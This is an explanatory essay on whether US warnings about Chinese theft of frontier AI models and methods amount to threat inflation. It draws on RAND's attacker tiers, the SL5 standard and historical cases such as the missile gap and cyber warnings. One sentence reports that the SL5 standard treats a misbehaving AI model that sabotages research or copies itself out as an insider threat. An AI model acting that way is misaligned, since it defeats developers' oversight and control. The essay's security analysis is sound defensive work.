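# Threat inflation and the focus on China in AI security debates

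## The dispute over who threatens AI developers

US officials and AI companies often describe protecting advanced AI as a defence against theft by the Chinese state. Critics say much of this talk is threat inflation, meaning that it presents a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. They also say it draws attention away from criminals and disloyal employees, and casts suspicion on researchers born in China. Few people on either side doubt that China has capable spies, but the two sides disagree about what this implies for AI companies and their employees.

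Frontier AI developers are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. Worry about their security has grown with the rivalry between the United States and China. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that China-based companies were copying American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

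### What a developer has to lose

The best-known asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, a thief avoids the cost of training and gets a copy that the developer can no longer monitor or restrict. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The size of the weights helps the defender, because those of a frontier model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

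Training methods are much harder to secure than model weights. They exist in code, documents, conversation and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable fit into a few sentences. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the "AI 2027" scenario, Dean (2025) put a useful share of a month's secrets at about a kilobyte of text and the weights at two terabytes. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND report, that stolen weights let a thief use one model, while a stolen method helps with every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before publication could have improved each of its own models, though it would not have gained a working model from the theft. A method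 is worth little, however, to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Chip and data-centre designs take even more investment to use, since someone has to build the hardware. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took more than 2,000 pages of such material, including the architecture of Google's own AI chips, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. Plans, such as what a company will build next, probably lose their value fastest, except for descriptions of the company's security arrangements, which can help a thief get everything else.

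Which asset people most want to protect partly determines which attacker they see as the main threat. A criminal gang could use stolen weights immediately but could do little with a training recipe except sell it, whereas a well-equipped rival laboratory might prefer the recipe.

### Threat models and attacker tiers

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would do it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the adversary is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber powers. The assets are the company's most capable models, the research and software that would let someone else build comparable ones, the input data (which an attacker could poison) and the outputs (which an attacker could use to distil the models). The routes of attack include insiders, suppliers, break-ins, network attacks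 and the signals that hardware leaks. The standard also counts a misbehaving AI model, one that sabotages research or copies itself out, as a kind of insider. Its building requirements depend on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the loss of methods.

Much of the vocabulary for describing attackers comes from the 2024 RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC.

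| Level | Name | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million |
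| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state support | Up to $1 billion |

Each level of attack has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, defined as protection that would probably stop such an attack. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop one.

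The levels describe operations, not countries. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Calling China "an OC5 actor" therefore means that it could mount such an operation, not necessarily that it has mounted one against an AI company. China belongs in the top tier, where Dean's forecast puts it, but so do other states. To convey the scale of the best-resourced states' cyber efforts, RAND cited 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, an FBI director's implication that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an alleged North Korean cyber budget of $400 million to $800 million. Most analysts would add Russia to this group.

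The American entry matters to Chinese developers, who have their own threat models. Several Chinese laboratories raised the possibility of model theft in an industry report as early as 2021, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Tencent has since published advice on protecting model weights.

A single scale has drawbacks. It puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a criminal syndicate, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, and it leaves out motive. Other schemes separate such attributes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one, the STIX vocabulary for sharing information about cyber threats, which lists an attacker's type, role and sophistication separately. Real operations also cross the tiers, as when a state recruits an employee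 and combines its own money with an insider's access.

### Interest, attempt, success, consequence

The sentence "China is stealing American AI" can assert at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that China threatens AI developers can be about interest, attempts, success or consequences. A claim of interest is that the Chinese state wants the technology. Thiergart and colleagues write that states in general have strong incentives to acquire models able to automate AI research. A claim of attempt is that someone has tried to get it. In 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence was posing as online recruiters to reach people with privileged information, an alleged effort not confined to AI. The American Conservative reported both the warning and the Chinese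 foreign ministry's dismissal of it. A claim of success is that the attacker obtained the material, as Ding obtained Google's files. A claim of consequence is about what the loss would change. For instance, Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of an AI able to do AI research would erase the American lead.

Attribution, or identifying who carried out an intrusion, is a separate question, because investigators can be certain that an intrusion was attempted or succeeded but unsure who did it.

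Writers on the subject regularly use evidence for one claim to support another. The article in Splice Today pairs China's published strategy of turning civilian technology to military use with Ding's conviction. The pairing suggests that the state directed him, but neither the strategy, which is evidence of interest, nor the copied files, which are evidence of one man's success, establishes this. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, moves within a few lines from the judgement that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely targeting" American laboratories to the statement that the laboratories' research is critically vulnerable. Both claims, one about attempts and the other about defences, could be true even if nothing had been stolen.

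Harjas makes a similar jump from better evidence. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. It is fair to infer that a state could probably do the same, but the break-in is not evidence that a state has tried. Dean's evidence is weaker. He cites a poll at security workshops in which most respondents expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030, and treats the consensus as a sign of how poor current security is, although the poll collected forecasts and did not measure defences.

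Some evidence concerns a different danger, the misuse of AI products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government had used its Claude model to automate much of an effort to steal information from around 30 organisations. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that many security specialists thought it was unclear what part AI had played. Even on Anthropic's account, the group did not steal Claude itself.

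Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and understate the threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this does not rule out failed attempts, undetected thefts, or the theft of things other than weights.

### Three criticisms of the focus on China

Critics who say the threat is exaggerated start from that gap in the record. After years of warnings, they can say, the public has seen no confirmed case of the central event. The warnings rest largely on motive and capability, which every great power always has, and the lack of confirmed cases is attributed to secrecy, so it can never count against the claim. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, concedes in *The AI Security Landscape* that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", while insisting that the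 threat is real. Critics can also argue that theft would have limited consequences. If the American lead is six to nine months, a stolen model saves China about that much time and provides none of the chips needed to run it widely or to train the next one.

Critics who allege misdirection accept that the danger may be real but object to where attention goes. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could exploit several routes to a company's methods, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these depend on the defender's mistakes and not on the attacker's skill. RAND's 2024 report called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company with otherwise good ordinary security. Its examples of leading models that had already left their developers' control, from Meta and the French company Mistral, were leaks to the public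 internet. A company that focuses on foreign intelligence services may neglect these risks.

The National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado argued that OpenAI's reports on covert Chinese operations let the company pose as a defender while it lobbied against regulation by claiming that rules would hamper competition with China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, rejected the argument that America must develop AI as fast as possible because China will not slow down. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists went further, arguing that a zero-sum view of AI ties between the two countries could damage American security.

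The remaining criticism is that focusing on China casts suspicion on Chinese people. NEPC objects that the framing makes an enemy of "all Chinese people". Specialists worry most about leaks through people, such as a bribed employee, a planted job candidate or a careless conversation, so a developer that fears China may suspect its Chinese staff first. Dean's estimate supports the critics. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 staff at a leading American developer are passing secrets to the other side, a rate borrowed from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That would be five people, and Dean does not suggest where they were born. An employer who treated Chinese birth as a warning sign would place many loyal researchers under suspicion to look for a handful of people who might come from anywhere.

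### The case that the danger is real and under-defended

Those who take the threat seriously are not reassured by the absence of publicly known thefts. The most capable intruders typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. On this view, the number of detected thefts would be lowest where the attackers are most skilled. There is also evidence of Chinese interest. Lohn (2026), who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission that China's pursuit of AI is part of its recent history of acquiring foreign technology and sensitive data.

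RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Sella Nevo, that report's first-named author, wrote a year later in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's top-priority operation. Nevo does not expect competition to close the gap, because a developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign power steals or tampers with its model, and a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' published commitments as of 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

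This camp also answers each criticism. A lead of a few months could matter if the stolen model can do AI research, because those months might decide who builds everything that comes after. The insider and state threats overlap because states work through insiders; *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes foreign governments seeking access to American AI through recruitment and through applicants who lie to employers about who they are. Measures that limit what any one employee can copy also hamper an outsider who has taken over that employee's account. As for suspicion of Chinese-born staff, Thiergart and colleagues propose basing the depth of vetting on what a person can access, which need not involve birthplace.

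Their most urgent argument is that secure buildings, specialised chips and vetted staff take years to put in place. The task force behind the SL5 standard aims only to give companies the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. A developer that waited for a confirmed theft before starting would already have lost a model and would remain exposed for years while it built its defences.

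## What threat inflation is, and how past cyber warnings turned out

Political scientists took up the phrase "threat inflation" in earnest after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) asked why Americans had accepted the Bush administration's claims that Saddam Hussein was close to acquiring nuclear weapons and was cooperating with al-Qaeda, even though people inside and outside the government had the information to refute nearly all of them. The usual definition comes from a 2009 essay collection, *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*. Its editors, Thrall and Cramer, define it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify".

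A person who makes an inflated claim may believe it. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns beginners on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling them about skiers killed by avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Officials often exaggerate in the same way, by describing a possible disaster without giving its probability.

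Kaufmann lists four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution. The claims may go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, or the speaker may assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another. The speaker may also accept evidence for the worst case more readily than evidence against it. Finally, the argument may be circular, as when the administration cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

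### Why exaggerated claims win acceptance

Control over secrets is a large part of Kaufmann's explanation. Shortly before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, which were central to the case for war, had no nuclear purpose. The dissents became public in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

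Officials also benefit from deference. No other American institution has the president's standing on national security, and outside experts struggle to contradict the White House. When international inspectors found no active Iraqi nuclear programme, Vice President Cheney said their director was wrong. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52% to 36%.

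The press mostly repeated the claims. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) retells the best-known case. The New York Times ran a front-page story about the tubes that relied on anonymous administration officials, and Cheney then cited the story on television as public evidence. Kaufmann cites a count of network news reports from early 2003 in which more than half of the 393 quoted sources were American officials and only 4% were Americans expressing doubt.

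The Cato chapter adds an economic explanation. If a policy rewards a few organisations heavily and costs everyone else a little, those few will pay for studies, experts and publicity, and hardly anyone else will find it worth the effort to check their claims. Since few outsiders can afford satellites or informants, most information about foreign threats comes from agencies whose budgets depend on those threats. By the same reasoning, policies that a few would pay for and everyone would benefit from will be neglected, a description that fits security requirements for AI developers fairly well.

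Scholars disagree about how much each cause matters. Thrall and Cramer's book compares four competing types of explanation: realism (states reacting to power), domestic politics, psychological error, and constructivism (shared ideas about who is an enemy). In an earlier thesis, *National security panics*, Cramer (2002) tested eight hypotheses on three American panics about Soviet strength, in 1950, 1960 and 1980, and found that domestic politics explained them best, though real uncertainty contributed in 1950. In *Selling the Market Short?*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offered competing explanations of the Iraq case. Kaufmann had already cautioned that a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

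### The missile gap

The panic of 1960 over a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) is unusually instructive because the true number of Soviet missiles eventually came out. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to an internal CIA review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Later forecasts were lower and differed by agency (Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). The sharpest cut came in the September 1961 estimate, which the State Department later published (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Two years after that, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), another estimate the State Department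 later published, gave the number of first-generation launchers the Soviet Union had deployed.

| Estimate | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles, as a possibility |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| 1960, Air Force view | Mid-1961 | About 200 missiles |
| 1960, Army and Navy view | Mid-1961 | About 50 missiles |
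| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |
| October 1963 | The whole first-generation deployment | 4 launchers at one complex |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960 and concludes that the United States never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the alleged gap. The gap seemed real partly because politicians compared early forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department did not start presenting what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960.

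The people who wrote the estimates seem to have made a mostly honest mistake. They had good evidence about missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. The estimators consulted 40 outside advisers in 1958 and 1959. They reasoned, correctly, that failing to see missile bases in a country they could barely observe did not prove there were none.

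The Air Force, which would receive most of the money for American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which were competing for that money, gave the lowest from the same data. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that few in the CIA or the Air Force took the low estimates seriously, partly because the motive behind them was so plain. Yet the low estimates were the closest to the truth, though still many times too high. If a speaker stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show which way the claim is wrong.

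Kaplan also describes an example of circular reasoning. In August 1958 the CIA director told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democratic critic of President Eisenhower, that the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, a former aide to Symington who now worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. The Soviets were forecast to deploy hundreds of missiles soon, so Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests. In fact the forecast was wrong, and the CIA's own staff were slow to accept this.

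Here secrecy hid reassuring evidence, the reverse of what happened over Iraq. Eisenhower had photographs from the U-2 spy plane that suggested, but did not prove, that the Soviet force was not large, and he would not tell Symington about the flights. After 1958, strategists at RAND no longer received the national estimates and relied on Air Force figures, without knowing that these were now well above everyone else's. They tested their conclusions against a range of assumptions, as careful analysts should, but the whole range was far too high. Soviet statements were also unreliable, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Americans to believe his boast that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

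In April 1960 a working group of specialists found only one operational Soviet ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, according to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense. But the official forecast barely changed through that year's presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel spying for the West settled the question in 1961, and forecasting then improved quickly. The September 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force had predicted about 250. The count in October 1963 was 105 to 120.

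### Judging a warning without the true figure

Most arguments about threats are never settled by evidence as clear as satellite photographs. "Disinterested analysis" is then hard to find, because the people with access to the secrets usually have budgets or careers at stake, and people without such stakes usually lack access. Three of Kaufmann's signs are useful here because they concern how someone argues, so an outsider can notice them without knowing how many missiles exist. They are circular arguments, double standards and always assuming the worst case.

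How much a lack of evidence should lower an estimate depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a spy has stolen a particular AI model. If the developer would have noticed and announced a theft nine times in ten, its silence should lower the analyst's estimate to about 9%. If it would have done so only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Missile estimators in 1958 also had a poor chance of detecting what they were looking for. Their chance was much better by late 1961, when they judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely to be. The lack of any confirmed theft of model weights from AI companies is therefore evidence against theft only to the extent that the companies could detect it.

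Warnings are also hard to judge when people act on them, because a danger that has been averted can look afterwards like one that never existed. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people still argue about whether the money prevented a disaster. The best evidence is that countries that had done much less also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries may have had fewer vulnerable systems or benefited from corrections made elsewhere. In the case of the missile gap, American precautions cannot explain why missiles that analysts believed were already in place turned out not to exist.

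Governments also underestimate threats, sometimes badly. In July 1948, American analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to an article published by the CIA, they repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive says the office responsible for the estimates ignored secret reports about the production of distilled calcium, a material used in making uranium metal, in East Germany. The office was still circulating the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

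The missile forecasters later made this mistake too. They had overestimated Soviet ICBMs for 1961, but in 1963 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969, when it actually had about a thousand. In the 1970s these underestimates were emphasised by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose warnings had made the original missile gap intellectually respectable. By then American analysts were overestimating again. Pavel Podvig's research on the Soviet build-up of that decade, summarised in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, found that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

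Domestic politics can lead states to neglect threats as well as panic about them. *Unanswered Threats*, Stangler's review of Randall Schweller's book of the same name, summarises Schweller's argument that internal political constraints keep some states from responding to dangerous rivals. Britain and France in the 1930s are the usual example. A reader who treats every official warning as inflated will therefore sometimes be wrong, with serious consequences.

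### The digital Pearl Harbor

Warnings about computer attacks offer a closer comparison with AI security, and there have been enough of them to look for a pattern. The security writer Winn Schwartau told Congress in 1991 that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen. The Technology Liberation Front's *Prophecies of Doom & the Politics of Fear in Cybersecurity Debates* (2011) complained that hardly any article or hearing on the subject was free of a digital Pearl Harbor, a "cyber Katrina" or a "cyber 9/11". In 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned that attackers could derail passenger trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

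Brito and Watkins wrote the best-known reply. They accepted that criminals and hostile states posed real risks, but argued that officials offered almost no evidence of catastrophic threats that the public could verify. They mainly criticised a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, which called cybersecurity a battle the United States was losing. The commission listed cases of espionage against government computers without explaining how they amounted to a national crisis. It also reported that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins pointed out that probing a network is like trying doorknobs to see which are unlocked, so the number of probes doesn't show how many intruders got in. They also feared the growth of a "cyber-industrial complex" that would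 create demand for its own products. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* welcomed the debate but argued that Brito and Watkins had drawn the wrong conclusions.

Academic sceptics examined more closely what a computer attack can achieve. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He found that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions, and that what people called cyberwar was sabotage, espionage or subversion carried out by new means. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that a cyberattack on its own gives only a temporary advantage, because victims can usually repair the damage. The attacking state must therefore be ready to exploit that advantage by force before the victim recovers, and the countries best able to do so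 are already militarily strong.

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110, most of them minor, involving only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. Their data are good evidence that states were not constantly launching destructive attacks, since a blackout or a derailed train is hard to hide. They are much weaker evidence about espionage, because successful spying goes undiscovered. The data also leave out crime.

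The absence of a catastrophe by 2011 was evidence against claims that an attack was imminent, but it could not show that one would never come. If the chance of a digital Pearl Harbor had been the same every year since 1991, twenty years without one would still have been statistically compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with an annual chance as high as one in seven.

### How loss surveys go wrong

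Many warnings include an estimate of financial losses. In 2009 the security company McAfee announced that businesses worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion through stolen or leaked information and the cost of repairs. It had projected the figure from a survey in which about 800 companies estimated their own intellectual property losses at $4.6 billion. President Obama used the trillion-dollar figure in a speech a few months later.

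Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, of Microsoft Research, showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) why survey estimates of cybercrime losses deserve little trust. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so even a sample that represents the population well may give a very inaccurate estimate of the total. Respondents also report their own losses, which the survey company rarely checks.

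In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 adults in a country with 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. If 20 respondents say they lost $200 each, their combined $4,000 becomes a national estimate of $800 million. If one more respondent reports losing $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion, about 93% of the new $10.8 billion total. If that person typed an extra zero and lost only $5,000, the estimate should be $1.8 billion. If the answer is accurate but such losses are very rare, another survey of 1,000 people would probably miss them and produce an estimate near $800 million.

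These errors do not cancel out as they can in an opinion poll, because nobody reports a negative loss to offset a wild exaggeration. Florêncio and Herley found that one or two answers supplied most of the total in some surveys. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft, two responses would have added $37 billion to the estimate if the researchers had not excluded them.

The value of stolen trade secrets is also hard to estimate because the owner still has the secret after the theft. The loss depends on what the thief does with it. A company that counts everything it spent on research as its loss assumes that the thief has gained the full benefit and that its own advantage has vanished.

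### What happened instead

Three operations give a fair idea of what followed the warnings. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles records of US government employees, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies used the code to enter nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese hackers, in an operation known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies and obtained call records and some officials' conversations.

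These three were espionage, as one would expect from Rid's argument, but NotPetya was sabotage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released this destructive program through Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, a rough figure that warrants some of the same caution as the surveys. Gartzke's point about repair held up reasonably well, since Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The attack also took place during an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. But most of the victims outside Ukraine had no part in that conflict, and a theory about what states gain from an attack is of little help in judging the harm to bystanders.

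Volt Typhoon is the hardest of the five to assess. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. Partly because many of the targets had little intelligence value, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied it. The access is well documented, but the agencies inferred its purpose, and no such disruption has been seen. Gartzke's argument that cyberattacks are most useful alongside military force is not reassuring here, because it implies that hidden access to a rival's infrastructure is most valuable to a state that expects it may have to fight.

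The sceptics were right to doubt the most dramatic warnings. The mass-casualty attacks that officials described in 2010–12 did not happen in the following decade, and the figures given for cybercrime were often close to worthless. The sceptics were less accurate about espionage, which the 2008 commission had documented but they considered too ordinary to justify much alarm. OPM's inspector general had reported weak security for years in routine audits, which proved a much better guide to the risk than officials' speeches. The sceptics also gave too little weight to damage spreading through shared software, which is how the SolarWinds and NotPetya attacks reached thousands of organisations at once.

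This record suggests giving more credence to an AI security warning that identifies a weakness and a likely intruder than to one that describes a catastrophe. It also suggests asking what a thief could do with the stolen material, which most cyber warnings did not address.

### Whether a thief can use what was stolen

In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), Jon Lindsay accepted that Chinese hackers were stealing a great deal but questioned whether China could turn it into a competitive advantage, especially in the most advanced industries. Even after a perfect theft, an operation can fail at any of several later steps. Someone has to find the useful files among everything the hackers took, translate them, and get them to a company or laboratory that needs them. Engineers there must understand the material well enough to apply it, and the product must then compete with whatever the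 victim has developed in the meantime.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships fairly quickly because shipbuilding skills carried over from one country to another. A modern stealth fighter is so complex that much of the knowledge needed to build it exists only in the experience of teams that have done so. China had access to stolen American designs but still struggled for years to produce a comparable aircraft, particularly its engines.

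The first Soviet atomic bomb is a counterexample. Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium design, which spies had given them, and historians commonly credit the theft with saving them a year or two. They still had to find uranium and build reactors, but they were excellent physicists who already understood the problem and had nearly unlimited state support. How much a country gains from stealing a technology depends heavily on how close it already is to building it.

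This limits how far Lindsay's argument applies to AI know-how. It applies best to hardware designs like those Linwei Ding took from Google. It also applies to large bodies of training software, which a company writes for its own machines and which may be nearly useless without the engineers who maintain it. It applies much less to a short description of a method that works. If the American lead is six to nine months, as David Sacks put it, Chinese laboratories are close enough to understand such a description immediately. They could also learn from a rival's failures and save the computing time needed to repeat them. And AI has made the early steps Lindsay describes easier, because language models can now sort and translate large quantities of stolen documents.

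The argument is weakest for model weights. Someone who steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build the jet, but a file of weights is already the finished product. To run the model, the thief needs suitable chips, software and a description of the architecture, but not a factory or the developer's experience in training models. Engineers around the world have used open-weight models to practise the skills the thief would still need.

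Lindsay's argument still holds on how long the thief's advantage lasts. A stolen model gets no updates and falls behind as the developer releases better ones. The thief can train it further or use its answers to improve another model, but still lacks the methods used to build the original. The exception, which Harjas fears, is a stolen model that can do AI research. It could help build its own successor as fast as the thief's supply of chips allowed.

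## Official warnings and disclosed evidence of Chinese state interest

Chinese leaders have announced their interest in AI, and security companies have described a few attempts to hack people who work on it. There is less evidence that such attempts have succeeded. Western governments have repeatedly warned about the theft of AI, but mostly without citing cases that outsiders could check. Claims about the consequences of a theft are still forecasts.

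### Chinese plans and the intelligence law

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, summarises the plan's measures, which include research, training and recruiting specialists, cooperation between industry and universities, and new regulations. These are ordinary tools of industrial policy. The plan is good evidence that the Chinese state wants to lead in AI, but not that it intends to steal what it needs. The report does consider it "almost certain" that China will also continue to use economic espionage and foreign recruitment. It also compares American perceptions of Chinese AI to the Cold War missile gap.

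People who warn about Chinese employees and companies often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Under Article 7, Chinese organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. No article orders anyone to steal foreign trade secrets or to volunteer information.

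Lawyers disagree about how much protection this wording gives. A Chinese law firm commissioned by the telecommunications company Huawei concluded that the state could not use the law to make Huawei put backdoors in its equipment. Critics replied that the Communist Party controls the courts where a company would have to fight such a demand. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the text matters less than foreigners suppose. If the state can pressure a company without a law, then neither a narrow nor a broad reading of this one changes the risk much.

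Whether the state can pressure a particular person matters more. It can pressure a company based in Beijing, and may be able to pressure an engineer in California whose parents live in China. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) describes two men arrested in the United States over alleged work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, who said they had not been free to refuse. Defendants have an obvious reason to say this, though it may well be true. The legal duty falls only on Chinese citizens, and China treats emigrants who become Americans as having given up Chinese nationality. The law is therefore evidence of the state's power over some people, but not of what any of them has done.

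### Official warnings

In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. Almost half of its nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases concerned China. In October 2023 Wray spoke of about 2,000 active investigations into the Chinese government's efforts to steal information. The 2020 and 2023 totals do not show a trend, because the first covers all China-related counterintelligence cases and the second covers only information theft.

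A case every ten hours comes to nearly 900 a year. But these are investigations, and the FBI can open a preliminary one based on an allegation. Their number also depends on how many agents the bureau assigns to the work. Wray did not say how many concerned AI, and outsiders cannot examine an investigation unless it reaches court.

Wray gave the 2023 figure around the time he appeared at Stanford University with the other domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes alliance. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, reported there "a sharp rise in aggressive attempts by other states" to steal competitive advantage, according to Stockhead's *Five Eyes go public over brazen China threat*. McCallum listed AI among the technologies at stake.

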